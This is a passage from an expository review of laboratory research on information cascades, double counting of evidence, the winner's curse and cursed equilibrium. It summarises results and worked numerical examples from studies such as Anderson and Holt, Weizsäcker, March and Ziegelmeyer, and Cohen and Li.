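In the queue where each signal has a precision of 2/3, a third player who holds l should predict H after two predictions of H. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997) tested whether people do this. The experimenters picked one of two urns at random, and each participant privately saw a ball drawn from it. In the main design, the ball's colour pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time. Participants then took turns announcing which urn they thought it was, and earned money if they were right.

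When the first predictions agreed strongly enough to make copying rational, later participants usually copied them. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues later reanalysed 45 of these six-person sequences in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*. A cascade formed and lasted to the end in 64% of the sequences, and formed but broke in 27%. In theory nobody should break a cascade, but participants did so more than a quarter of the time when their own ball contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their ball agreed with it. Most of the errors therefore favoured the participant's own signal.

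### Did participants use Bayes' rule?

Someone who just counts predictions gets the same answer as Bayes' rule in most of these situations, so a correct choice is weak evidence of correct reasoning. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found 79 cases where the two methods give different answers in Anderson and Holt's second design, in which the less common colour made up 1/7 of one urn and 2/7 of the other. Participants followed their own signal in 52 of these cases and made the Bayesian choice in 39, including 21 where the Bayesian choice was to follow their own signal. Practice didn't help much. In the sessions Huck and Oechssler checked, participants made 84 of 108 decisions correctly in the first two rounds and 89 of 108 in the last two.

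Huck and Oechssler also put a cascade problem in the final exam of a microeconomics course that covered Bayes' rule. Each of the 63 students got one of three versions. A correct choice and a correct explanation were each worth about 5% of the course grade. In the table below, the states are renamed H and L, the prior probability of H is 0.49, and the numbers in brackets are signal precisions.

| Earlier predictions | Own signal | Rational choice | Chance that it is right | Students who chose it |
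|---|---|---|---|---|
| L (0.9) | h (0.9) | L | 0.51 | 6 of 21 |
| H, H (0.6) | l (0.65) | H | 0.54 | 7 of 21 |
| L, L, L, L (0.6) | h (0.65) | H | 0.54 | 16 of 21 |

In the last version, the four earlier predictions reveal only the first person's signal. The second, third and fourth people would have said L whatever they saw, because the prior slightly favours L. A student with a better signal should therefore break the cascade. Most did, but probably not for this reason, since only three of the 21 explained it correctly. Nobody gave a correct explanation in the other two versions.

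Of the 63 answers, 45 (71%) matched the student's own signal and 29 (46%) matched Bayes' rule. The paper's text gives 53% for Bayes' rule, which doesn't match its counts. The students knew that the earlier people had chosen rationally, so they had no reason to distrust those choices. In explaining their own choice, about 40% considered only their own signal or gave it too much weight.

These problems were hard, though, and the two choices were almost equally likely to be right. In the first version, a student who followed their own signal would be right 49% of the time instead of 51%. The exam shows that few people can do the calculation, but their mistakes would have made little difference to their results in a real prediction game.

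### Longer sequences

In a sequence of only six players, it is hard to tell a lasting cascade from one that hasn't broken yet. Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 players at Caltech and UCLA, paying $1 for a correct prediction and 10 cents for a wrong one. They counted a cascade as starting when one urn had two more predictions than the other, not counting predictions made during earlier cascades.

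| Precision | Players | Sequences | Sequences with an unbroken cascade | Cascades per sequence | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 5/9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 6/9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 6/9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

According to the standard theory, nearly all of these 322 sequences should have had a single cascade that lasted to the end, but only 25 did. In 84% of breaks, the player who broke the cascade had seen a ball that contradicted it, so a break gave later players information about the urn.

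After a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time, whereas after a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct more than 21% of the time. This difference explains the "self-correcting" in the paper's title. Still, most wrong cascades that broke re-formed on the same wrong answer, so correction depended on cascades breaking many times.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players make mistakes, make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and know that others do the same. A player who gives H a probability of π (pi) predicts H with probability

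1 / [1 + exp(λ(1 − 2π))]

Here λ measures how reliably players choose the better option, from 0 (pure chance) upwards. It is unrelated to the earlier λ for a rival's truthfulness. The basic model's estimate is 6.1. At that value, a player who thinks H is 67% likely predicts it 88% of the time, and one who thinks it is 90% likely does so more than 99% of the time.

Every prediction then reveals a little about the player's signal, because players are more likely to break a cascade when their signal contradicts it. In this model, beliefs eventually converge to the truth, which they can't do in the standard theory when signals are this weak. Small mistakes by individuals therefore help the group, although players still make mistakes even after the evidence has become overwhelming.

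### How strong does the evidence have to be?

Whether a participant should copy earlier predictions depends on how reliable those predictions were, and real players are less reliable than the players in the theory. To account for this, Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 cascade experiments and counted how often copying would have been correct. Suppose that, in one experiment, 100 participants held l after seeing two predictions of H, and the state was H in 64 of these cases. Predicting H against their own signal would have been right 64% of the time. Someone with an accurate view of how others behaved should contradict their signal whenever this figure is above 50%.

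The average participant copied others only when the odds that their own signal was wrong were above about 2 to 1, although 1 to 1 should have been enough. When copying was the better choice, participants earned 53% of what they could have earned, slightly more than random choices would have earned.

If A in the running example behaved like Weizsäcker's average participant, it would copy B only if B's precision were above 0.75, instead of above 0.6.

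Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, objected to how Weizsäcker measured the value of copying. Participants knew the prior and the precision of the signals, but Weizsäcker's method in effect estimated both from the urns and balls drawn. In a small sample, those draws could differ a lot from the true odds. In four of the experimental treatments, the method implied that the first player, who had nobody to copy, should have contradicted their own signal.

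This kind of error can make reasonable people look biased. Some situations will appear by chance to favour copying when they don't, and participants who rightly follow their own signals in them will seem mistaken. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues checked this with theoretical players who had correct beliefs about others and made only occasional mistakes. These players contradicted their own signals 88% of the time when they should have, but Weizsäcker's method gave a figure of 61%.

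Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true priors and precisions, using 30,683 decisions from 13 experiments. About 95% of their data overlapped with Weizsäcker's.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the signal is wrong at which half of participants contradict it | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| The same figure as odds | 2.1 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| How often participants contradicted their signal when they should have | 44% | 60% |

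With the corrected method, participants earned 87% of what was possible when they should have copied and 93% when they should have followed their own signal. The bias cost them much less than Weizsäcker's figures suggested, but it is still there. The data reject the hypothesis that participants judged the evidence correctly, and even when the incentives were equal, participants were less likely to choose well if the earlier predictions contradicted their signal.

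Sampling error may not account for the whole gap between the two estimates. Weizsäcker's (2008) web appendix repeats the analysis using only situations that occurred more than 100 times, where sampling error should be smaller. The fitted line still implies that half of participants contradict their signal only when it has about a 66% chance of being wrong, again odds of about 2 to 1.

The two analyses also disagree about unanimous predictions. Weizsäcker found that participants learned better when all the earlier predictions agreed, even after accounting for the incentives. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found that this was only because unanimous predictions were more valuable evidence, not because they were easier to interpret.

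The tendency to favour one's own signal may also depend on experience. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues say it almost disappeared in their own experiment, which had nearly 20,000 decisions in a single game. They argue for designs like this, in which participants face many different situations.

### Overconfidence or distrust?

People who copy too little may be overweighting their own signal, or they may doubt that others used their signals properly. These explanations are hard to separate using predictions alone. When Goeree and colleagues added overweighting to their model, they estimated that participants treated their own signal as if it were about 2.5 signals. For a signal that is correct 2/3 of the time, this raises the odds from 2 to about 5.5, enough to outweigh two opposing earlier predictions taken at face value (odds of 4).

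But a model in which players think some others are less sophisticated, or even choosing at random, fits the data almost as well. When the model includes both effects, the estimated weight drops from 2.5 signals to 1.8, which is no longer enough to outweigh the two predictions.

Çelen, Geng and Li (2020), in *Belief Error and Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, tested whether people distrust others' guesses by asking what they would pay to see them. Each of 100 students in Xiamen saw one ball and made a first guess about the urn. The students then stated how much they would pay to see either more balls from the urn or the first guesses of other participants, each of whom had also seen one ball. A correct final guess earned 300 tokens. If everyone guesses the urn that their ball makes more likely, three guesses contain the same information as three balls, so both should be worth the same.

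Participants offered less for the guesses. The table gives the results from sessions in which they didn't learn the right answer after each round.

| Precision of each ball | Average price for three balls | Average price for three guesses | Actual discount | Discount justified by others' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 94 | 74 | 21% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 97 | 76 | 22% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 98 | 79 | 19% | 9% |

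Some distrust was reasonable, since first guesses matched the ball only 87% of the time at a precision of 0.6 and 97% at 0.9. The last column shows how much these mistakes reduce the value of three guesses to someone who reasons correctly and cares only about average earnings. Participants discounted the guesses by about 20% at every precision, which was too little when others made many mistakes and too much when they made few. Çelen and colleagues fit a model to all the data and conclude that, on average, people exaggerate others' errors.

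Participants offered prices that were far too high. Three extra balls were worth between 14 and 28 tokens. One extra ball was worth nothing, because it could at most produce a tie with the first, yet participants in these sessions offered about 50 to 65 tokens for it. The method of asking for prices may have led them to overbid, but it should have affected the prices of balls and guesses alike. A preference for seeing the evidence oneself would also lower the price of guesses, and the experiment can't fully separate that preference from distrust.

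Predictors may also follow their own signals to help later players, who can't learn those signals from a copied prediction. In a 2016 experiment, March and Ziegelmeyer compared players whose predictions were public with others whose predictions nobody saw. When the case for copying was fairly weak, the public players copied less, and the difference grew during the session. They concluded that many public players deliberately gave later players useful information, which would mean that some of the apparent bias in cascade experiments comes from generosity.

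### Counting the same evidence twice

People who fail to notice that earlier players were copying can be expected to make the opposite mistake and copy too much. Ordinary cascade experiments are bad at detecting this because copying a long run of predictions is usually the right choice. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018) designed a game in which counting the same evidence twice visibly hurts performance and players don't need Bayes' rule.

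Each player's signal was the difference between the number of heads and tails in 100 simulated coin flips. Players had to estimate the sum of their own signal and all the signals from earlier periods. They could see the earlier estimates but not the signals behind them. An exact answer paid £24, and each unit of error cost 25 pence.

When players move one at a time, each player after the first only has to combine their own signal with the previous player's estimate, which should already include all the earlier signals.

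When four players move at once, the third group has a harder problem. Suppose the first four signals are 8, −2, 4 and 6, which total 16. The players in the second group see these numbers and each add their own signal to 16. If their signals are 2, −4, 10 and 0, their estimates are 18, 12, 26 and 16, which total 72. This total counts the first group's 16 four times. A player in the third group should subtract 16 three times, which leaves 72 − 48 = 24, the true sum of the eight signals, and then add their own signal. A player who added up all the estimates on the screen would start from 88 instead of 24.

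The 168 participants, all students at University College London, did much better in the first version than in the second.

| | One at a time | Four at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Used the equilibrium rule | About 75% | 35% in period 3, about 10% in periods 4 to 6 |
| Errors in the direction of double counting | 72% | 78% |
| Best adjustment to what players inferred from others | Reduce by 31% | Reduce by 98% |
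| Effect of seeing others' estimates on average earnings | Raised them | Lowered them |

(The second column's figures for the equilibrium rule count only cases that required players to subtract earlier estimates.)

In the one-at-a-time version, participants earned 76% of the maximum, compared with the 71% they would have earned by ignoring everyone else. But after the third period only 17% gave exactly the right answer, because one player's mistake carried over to everyone who correctly added their own signal to the mistaken estimate. In one game, several players added up all the earlier estimates, and the estimates rose above 1,800 before other players brought them back down.

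A few such players could do more harm in a longer game. Eyster and colleagues simulated 48 moves with 81% of players following the equilibrium rule, 11% adding up all earlier estimates and 8% using only their own signal. The last player earned £8.26 on average, but would have earned £11.87 by ignoring everyone else.

In the four-at-a-time version, most games ended with estimates about ten times too far from zero. Participants relied heavily on other people's estimates, rather than sticking to their own signals, and failed to subtract the repeated information. The game makes this error unusually easy to measure, but adding numbers on a screen is quite different from reading forecasts or reviews, so the effect may not be the same size in those settings.

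### Testing the explanations separately

March and Ziegelmeyer (2018), in *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory*, found that people copied others both too little and too much in the same experiment. Seven players with signals of precision 2/3 predicted in public. Eight others saw these predictions and made their own in private, with signals of precision 0.57, 0.67 or 0.86 in different parts of the session.

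A run of identical public predictions never contained more evidence than about two signals, which give odds of 4 to 1 before accounting for the prior. A signal with a precision of 0.86 gives odds of 6 to 1, so a player who held one should always have followed it. But when the public predictions against their signal outnumbered those supporting it by four or more, the average player copied the majority. Treating four predictions as four independent signals would give odds of 16 to 1, which would explain the mistake. Players with these precise signals would have earned more if they had seen no predictions.

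Players with the weakest signals made the opposite mistake. When a single public prediction contradicted their signal, they copied the prediction only slightly more than half the time, even though the incentive to copy was 1.75 times as strong as the incentive to follow their signal.

March and Ziegelmeyer then ran three more experiments to find out where these errors came from. In the first, participants saw other players' signals directly, so they only had to combine them. In the second, they saw predictions from computers that they knew followed the rational strategy, so they had to work out which predictions revealed a signal and which were copies. In the third, the predictions came from people, so participants also had to judge how those people behaved. The table shows how many participants tended to copy too much or rely too heavily on their own signals.

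| What participants saw | Copied too much | Relied too much on own signal |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | 14% | 32% |
| Computers' predictions | 44% | 16% |
| People's predictions | 34% | 49% |

The share of participants who copied too much tripled when they had to infer signals from the computers' predictions. Those who copied too much seem to have treated each prediction as a new signal, even when the computer was only copying. Replacing the computers with people tripled the share who relied too much on their own signals. The average participant wrongly believed that other people responded only weakly to the signals they received, and so learned too little from the first few predictions.

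Participants also made errors in combining evidence, even when they could see all the signals. Those with a very precise signal of their own sometimes gave the other signals too much weight. The average participant went against such a signal when the incentive to follow it was 1.4 times as strong as the incentive to contradict it.

Distrust and double counting partly offset each other. Participants with precise signals copied too much when they saw the computers' predictions. Doubts about other people's behaviour reduced this error, but also made participants with weaker signals copy too little. Training people to trust their predecessors could therefore make them worse at interpreting a long run of copied predictions.

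Another study points to people's low opinion of others. In *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) asked participants for their beliefs before and after they received a private signal. According to March and Ziegelmeyer's summary of an earlier version, the answers fit a model in which people think they understand their own signal better than their predecessors understood theirs. The answers didn't fit the idea that early predictions have too much influence on later ones.

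### Can copying help when everyone has the same evidence?

In *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues found that when all the signals were public, seeing other people's predictions made people more accurate. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from those predictions, and anyone else might count the same signals twice.

Participants in groups of eight guessed the colour of an urn over 20 rounds. After each guess, every member got a new signal with a precision of 0.6. In one treatment, everyone could see all the signals so far. In another, they could also see everyone's earlier guesses. The best strategy in both treatments was to pick whichever colour had appeared more often in the signals.

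Participants who also saw others' guesses were right about 5% more often, and their groups were closer to unanimous. Seeing the guesses helped most when the two colours had come up a similar number of times. In these cases, participants chose the more frequent colour 79% of the time if they could see others' guesses and 73% if they couldn't. When one colour was well ahead, they paid almost no attention to what others had guessed.

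The most likely explanation is that participants used the other guesses to check their own reading of the data. Eight people who look at the same signals make different mistakes, so the majority guess is more reliable than most individual guesses. A participant who trusts the data when it is clear and the majority when it isn't can benefit from other people's guesses without ignoring the evidence.

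One weakness of the comparison is that all the sessions without guesses took place online, while half of those with guesses took place in a laboratory. The difference in setting probably doesn't explain the result, because participants who saw the guesses behaved almost identically online and in the laboratory.

Agranov and colleagues also studied groups whose signals were private. Participants who could see others' guesses did significantly better than those who saw only their own signals, even though inferring signals from guesses is difficult in a repeated game. Groups of eight did no better than groups of four, although the larger groups did do better when all signals and guesses were public.

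## Why is it harder to learn from a rival's action that has not been seen?

The participants in those experiments could at least see the predictions they were trying to interpret. A player who acts at the same time as its rival has to work out what each of the rival's possible actions would reveal, without knowing which one the rival will take. Economists call reasoning about events that nobody has observed yet *contingent thinking*. In a survey of the experiments, Niederle and Vespa define a failure of contingent thinking as choosing badly unless something directs one's attention to every relevant contingency, and choosing well when it does.

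### The takeover game

The best-known test is a game that Samuelson and Bazerman introduced in 1985. A firm is worth v to its owner and 1.5v to a buyer, where v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the owner knows v. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts it if it is at least v.

Suppose the buyer offers 60. The firm is worth 75 to the buyer on average, so 60 looks like a bargain. But the owner accepts only if v is at most 60. The firms that the buyer actually gets are worth 30 on average to their owners and 45 to the buyer, who therefore loses 15 on each accepted offer. For any offer b up to 100,

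E[1.5v | owner accepts b] = 1.5 × b/2 = 0.75b

so the buyer loses a quarter of whatever it pays. The best offer is nothing, even though every firm is worth more to the buyer than to its owner.

*The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) reports that most offers in earlier experiments were between 50 and 75. When researchers asked participants to write down their reasoning, a typical answer was that the firm was worth 75 to the buyer on average, so an offer of 65 would leave both sides with a good profit. This reasoning would be correct if the owner knew no more about v than the buyer did.

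### The winner's curse

Bidders can make the same mistake in a *common-value auction*, where the object is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. A bidder with signal s should not base its bid on E[V | s], the average value given its signal. It pays only if it wins, so it needs

E[V | s, my bid wins]

This is usually lower, because winning means that the other bidders' signals led them to bid less. The *winner's curse* is the loss or reduced profit of bidders who ignore this.

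*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) re-examines an experiment by Avery and Kagel (1997) in which two bidders compete for an object worth x + y. One bidder sees x and the other sees y, and the two signals are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 4. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, in what is called a *second-price auction*. A bidder with x = 2 who considers only its own signal expects y to average 2.5 and values the object at 4.5. But if both bidders bid more when their signals are higher, this bidder wins only when y is below 2. In those cases y averages 1.5, so the object is worth 3.5 on average.

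In the symmetric equilibrium, each player bids twice its signal. If the rival bids 2y, a player with signal x who wins earns x + y − 2y = x − y. This is positive exactly when x is the higher signal, which is also when a bid of 2x wins. The winner's average profit is 1. If both players instead bid their signal plus 2.5, the winner earns x − 2.5, which is a loss for any signal below 2.5 and averages 0.5.

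| Bidding rule | Bid with a signal of 2 | Bid with a signal of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: 2x | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Own signal only: x + 2.5 | 4.50 | 6.50 |
| Inexperienced participants: 1.13x + 2.64 | 4.90 | 7.16 |
| Experienced participants: 1.34x + 1.99 | 4.67 | 7.35 |

The inexperienced participants' bids were statistically consistent with the rule that uses only one's own signal, but not with equilibrium. Experience moved bids towards equilibrium, but slowly.

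Winning is worse news about an item's value when there are more rivals. Suppose each bidder's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 too low to 10 too high, errors are independent, and the bidder with the highest estimate wins. The winner's estimate is 5 too high on average against two rivals and 9.6 too high against 50. Thaler (1988) quotes Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three petroleum engineers who first described the winner's curse in 1971, as saying that an oil company should feel "ill" after outbidding 50 others for a tract of land.

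The evidence from real auctions is mixed. Charness and Levin cite a 1987 study of oil and gas leases by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau, who found that firms made profits on average but that most would have made more by cutting all their bids by a constant factor. Many would have made hundreds of millions of dollars more. In laboratory experiments from 1986 onwards, Kagel and Levin found overbidding in several types of auction. According to Cohen and Li, overbidding persists despite high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among very experienced bidders. Managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts in their jobs, did no better than students in a laboratory auction.

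### Cursed equilibrium

In *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005), Eyster and Rabin gave this mistake a precise form. A *fully cursed* player knows how likely each state is, given its own signal, and knows how often its rivals take each action. But it treats the two as unrelated. It replaces the true joint probability with a product:

P(state and rival's action | own signal) → P(state | own signal) × P(rival's action | own signal)

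A *cursed response* is the best reply to these incorrect probabilities. In a *cursed equilibrium*, every player makes a cursed response while correctly predicting how often the others take each action.

In the takeover game, a fully cursed buyer knows that the owner accepts an offer of b with probability b/100, but thinks the firm is worth 75 whether or not the owner accepts. The buyer therefore maximizes (b/100) × (75 − b) by offering 37.5. It would expect an average profit of 9 from offering 60, but would actually lose 9 on average. For partly cursed players, Eyster and Rabin give the cursed probabilities a weight of χ (chi) and the correct ones a weight of 1 − χ. A buyer with χ = ½ offers 30.

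The same mistake would never change a forecast in the running example. Suppose A holds h, B is truthful, and both announce simultaneously. A's advantage from predicting H instead of L is

(1 + φ)[P(H) − P(B says L)] + (1 + γ)[P(H) − P(B says H)]

This depends on how likely H is and how often B makes each forecast, but not on how the two are related. A cursed A therefore makes the right forecast, but it overestimates its payoff because it thinks B is right less often than B is. With γ = φ = 2, it expects a payoff of 0.29 when its true average payoff is 0. If taking part cost 0.2, a cursed A would take part and lose 0.2 on average.

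Cursed reasoning can also make people bid too little. Holt and Sherman (1994) ran the takeover game with firms worth between X and X + R to their owners, and with a computer as the seller. The correct offer is 2X, and the fully cursed offer is 1.25X + 0.375R.

| Firm's value to its owner | Correct offer | Cursed offer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

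In the last case, a higher offer attracts better firms, and a cursed buyer overlooks this benefit. Cohen and Li report that participants' offers were about right in the middle case and erred in the predicted direction in the first and last cases, by even more than the theory predicts. A taste for winning could explain the offers that were too high but not the ones that were too low.

### The same mistake without a rival

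Cursed equilibrium describes an error in reasoning about other people. Charness and Levin removed the seller from the takeover game to test whether the error requires another person. Participants saw 100 cards with values from 0 to 99. The computer turned the cards over and shuffled them, and each participant made a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, the participant paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value. Other versions had higher values or only two values, and some participants received more detailed instructions. The ranges below cover the different instructions and orders of play.

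| Possible card values | Best bid | Average bid | Share of bids that were best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 99 | 0 | 29 to 39 | 8% to 40% |
| 20 to 119 | 40 | 63 to 68 | 2% to 3% |
| 0 or 99 | 0 | 36 to 60 | 30% to 59% |
| 20 or 119 | 20 | 52 to 55 | 49% to 58% |

Participants overbid with no seller to misjudge, so a false belief about other people can't be the whole explanation.

With cards worth 0 or 99, the only sensible bids are 0 and 99. Bidding 99 gives an even chance of winning 49.5 or losing 99, an average loss of about 25. When the researchers presented these outcomes as lotteries to new participants, 39 out of 46 chose the one matching a bid of 0. For the version with 20 and 119, 30 out of 40 made the best choice. Most people who bid 99 therefore probably failed to work out what the bid would lead to, rather than wanting to gamble.

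Cursed reasoning can't explain these bids even if the computer counts as a seller. A cursed bidder would expect any card they won to be worth 74.25 on average, so they would see that bidding 99 loses money. When two values are equally likely, a buyer should offer the higher one if it is less than twice the lower one, but a cursed buyer does so only if it is less than 1.4 times the lower one. Cursed buyers would therefore offer the higher value too rarely, while real participants offer it too often.

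Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, tested whether uncertainty itself was part of the difficulty. In one version, participants made an offer for a single firm that was equally likely to be worth 20 or 120. In another, they made the same offer to two firms, one worth 20 and the other worth 120. An offer of 20 buys only the cheap firm and makes a profit of 10. An offer of 120 buys both, losing 90 on the cheap firm and gaining 60 on the other. The researchers doubled the payoffs in the uncertain version so that each offer had the same average payoff in both versions.

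Participants then faced other pairs of values. To count as maximizing, they had to offer the lower value when the two were far apart and the higher value when they were close. When they knew that both firms existed, 41.5% did this, compared with 19.5% when there was one firm of unknown value. Accounting for attitudes to risk barely changed the difference. Uncertainty explained about half of the gap between the one-firm problem with an unknown value and the same problem with a known value, and having to consider two values instead of one explained the rest.

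The participants also wrote advice for a future player. Those in the two-firm version were much more likely to mention the result of each sensible offer for each firm, four outcomes in all. Accounting for this reduced the difference in performance by more than half. People seem less likely to go through all the cases when they don't know which one they are in.

### Seen and supposed votes

Voting creates a similar problem, because a vote matters only when the others are evenly split. Suppose three people choose between H and L by majority. Two of them always vote H if the state is H, but each tosses a coin if the state is L. These two can disagree only if the state is L, so the third person should vote L, whatever their own signal. Voting L does no harm if the state is H, because the other two votes already give H a majority.

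Esponda and Vespa (2014) tested whether people could reason this way. According to a summary by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues, about 70% of participants eventually voted correctly when they could see the other votes, but only about 20% did when the same participants then had to vote without seeing them. Many participants could interpret the other votes but didn't do so when they had to imagine them. *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, a later study by Esponda and Vespa, found that focusing people on the cases where their choice mattered changed their behaviour in a wide range of problems, including auctions.

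The same is true of prices. In an experiment by Ngangoué and Weizsäcker (2021), traders learned from a price they could see, but not from a price they had to imagine when deciding what to do. Ellis and Spiegler (2026) cite this experiment in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*.

It is less clear how much of the winner's curse comes from this difficulty and how much from misunderstanding rivals. Nagel, Niederle and Vespa (2025) had participants bid against computers that copied the participants' own earlier bids. The participants should have known how those bids depended on the signals, but Cohen and Li report that similar errors still arose. This is evidence against a literal reading of cursed equilibrium, in which players believe that rivals with different signals behave alike. Moser also attributes a substantial part of the curse to mistakes in hypothetical thinking.

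Other experiments find both problems. Koch and Penczynski (2014), in *The Winner's Curse*, found that participants behaved differently in an auction than in a version that didn't require them to reason about future events. In both versions, they also bid very differently against simple computer opponents than against human ones, which suggests that they had trouble forming beliefs about human opponents. Louis (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, tested the same people for both problems. Many failed at contingent thinking without being cursed, and a similar share reasoned in a cursed way. A single average degree of cursedness would hide this difference.

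One result does not fit either explanation easily. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compares ordinary common-value auctions with strategically equivalent ones in which bidders are unsure of a probability instead of a value. Winning is equally bad news in both, so people who ignore this should overbid in both. Participants overbid heavily when the value was unknown but bid close to equilibrium when the probability was unknown. The paper attributes the difference to how participants estimated the object's worth, not to how they turned those estimates into bids.

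### Cursed reasoning without equilibrium

Cursed equilibrium assumes that players know how often their rivals take each action, which normally requires experience, but haven't noticed that their own reasoning loses them money. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, so Cohen and Li separate the mistake in inference from the assumption of equilibrium.

In their main example, the state is good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. Player 1 sees the state and can take part in a project, which pays it 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one. It therefore takes part only in the good state. Player 2 doesn't see the state and has to choose at the same time whether to enter. Staying out pays 0, and entering pays:

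| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 takes part** | 1 | 1 |
| **Player 1 stays out** | −1 | −5 |

Player 1 stays out only in the bad state, so the −1 never occurs. Entry is really worth

¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−5) = −½

and player 2 should stay out. A cursed player 2 also knows that player 1 will be absent a quarter of the time. But it thinks the state would still be good with probability 3/4 in that case, so it values entering alone at ¾ × (−1) + ¼ × (−5) = −2. It then values entry at

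¾ × 1 + ¼ × (−2) = +¼

and enters. A partly cursed player enters if χ is above 2/3. If player 2 could see player 1's choice first, it would enter only when player 1 took part, and would earn 3/4 on average.

Cohen and Li's solution, *cursed rationalizability*, starts with every action available to every player. It removes any action that isn't a cursed response to some belief about what the others might do, then repeats the process, allowing only beliefs about the actions that remain. In the example, the first round leaves player 1 taking part only in the good state, and the second leaves player 2 entering. Player 2 can work out from player 1's payoffs, without any experience, that player 1 takes part three quarters of the time. Its only mistake is to ignore what player 1's absence would reveal.

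The usual theory of how people play an unfamiliar game is *level-k reasoning*. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. If player 2 thinks player 1 takes part with probability q whatever the state, it values entry at 3q − 2. A level-1 player 2 who thinks player 1 tosses a coin values entry at −½ and stays out, and would enter only if it thought q was at least 2/3. A level-2 player 2 realizes that player 1 takes part only in the good state, draws the right inference and stays out, whatever level 0 does.

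In level-k models, players start with a wrong belief about level 0 but infer correctly at each later step. In cursed rationalizability, players repeat the error at every step, so further reasoning doesn't remove it. Someone who could explain exactly when player 1 would take part, but entered anyway, would fit cursed rationalizability and not level-k reasoning.

The two cursed theories often make the same predictions. In games where one player's choice of a higher action gives the others more reason to do the same, both theories set the same upper and lower limits on behaviour. In other games, cursed rationalizability can allow bets that cursed equilibrium rules out, because it doesn't require the players' beliefs about one another to be consistent.

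To apply their theory to the takeover game, Cohen and Li have to add the condition that players initially treat every action by the others as possible. Otherwise a buyer could believe that the seller would reject everything, and any offer would be a best response. With this condition, the theory predicts the cursed offers in Holt and Sherman's experiment and the own-signal bids in Avery and Kagel's. Cursed equilibrium predicts the same choices, so these experiments can't distinguish between the two theories. But they show that the mistake can explain the data without assuming that participants had learned how others behave. As Cohen and Li acknowledge, neither theory covers the errors people make when they have no opponent.

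### Where the chain of inference stops

Ellis and Spiegler offer an explanation that doesn't depend on opponents. They describe a problem as a set of variables linked by arrows from causes to effects. A two-person auction looks like this:

my signal → my bid → who wins ← rival's bid ← rival's signal

To learn from winning, a bidder has to reason backwards from the win to the rival's bid, which was probably low, and from that bid to the rival's signal, which was probably low too. In Ellis and Spiegler's main version, people can follow at most two links from something they know, and can't draw further conclusions from something they only suppose. The bidder knows its own signal and bid, so it can work out its chance of winning. But it goes no further, so its beliefs about the rival's bid and signal are the same as if it had learned nothing.

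This could also explain why two firms of known value are easier to think about than one firm of uncertain value. With one firm, the buyer's offer and the firm's value both affect whether the owner accepts, so the buyer has to work out what acceptance of its offer implies about the value. With two known firms, the buyer only has to work out the result of its offer for each firm. But a buyer who treats acceptance and value as unrelated makes the cursed mistake, which leads to offers that are too low in the two-value game, so this account explains why the problem is hard better than it explains the high offers.

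The theory is flexible, because a researcher can choose which links people can follow, but it does have testable consequences. Along a simple chain of causes, anyone who draws the right conclusion about a distant variable should also get the nearer ones right. Ellis and Spiegler also suggest experiments with number puzzles. Suppose a corner cell and the cell to its right add up to 10, while the corner cell and the one below it add up to 12. Someone who learns that the corner is 4 can find each of the others in one step. Someone who learns that the right-hand cell is 6 has to find the corner before the cell below. Either hint is enough to solve the puzzle, but the theory predicts that the first will help people more.

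### Sealed bids and open auctions

In an open auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. With two bidders, this is strategically equivalent to a sealed-bid second-price auction, since each bidder chooses the price at which to drop out. The accounts differ on whether people will treat the two formats alike. The table shows how high a bidder with a signal of 2 would bid in Avery and Kagel's auction against a rival who bids twice their own signal.

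| Account | Sealed bids | Open auction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inference | 4 | 4 |
| Fully cursed reasoning | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Level 1, with a random level 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Ellis and Spiegler's main version | As low as possible | 4 |

Ellis and Spiegler model the open auction by treating the rival's bid as known to the bidder. The bidder then needs only one step to infer the rival's signal from the bid, and values the object correctly.

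Their prediction for sealed bids is less realistic. The bidder fails to infer that winning means the rival bid low, so they expect to pay the average bid of 5 for an object they value at 4.5, and would rather lose. A bidder with a signal of 3 would value the object at 5.5 and bid as much as possible. Avery and Kagel's participants instead raised their bids gradually as their signals rose. The problem disappears in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, and the prediction is the same as for a cursed bidder.

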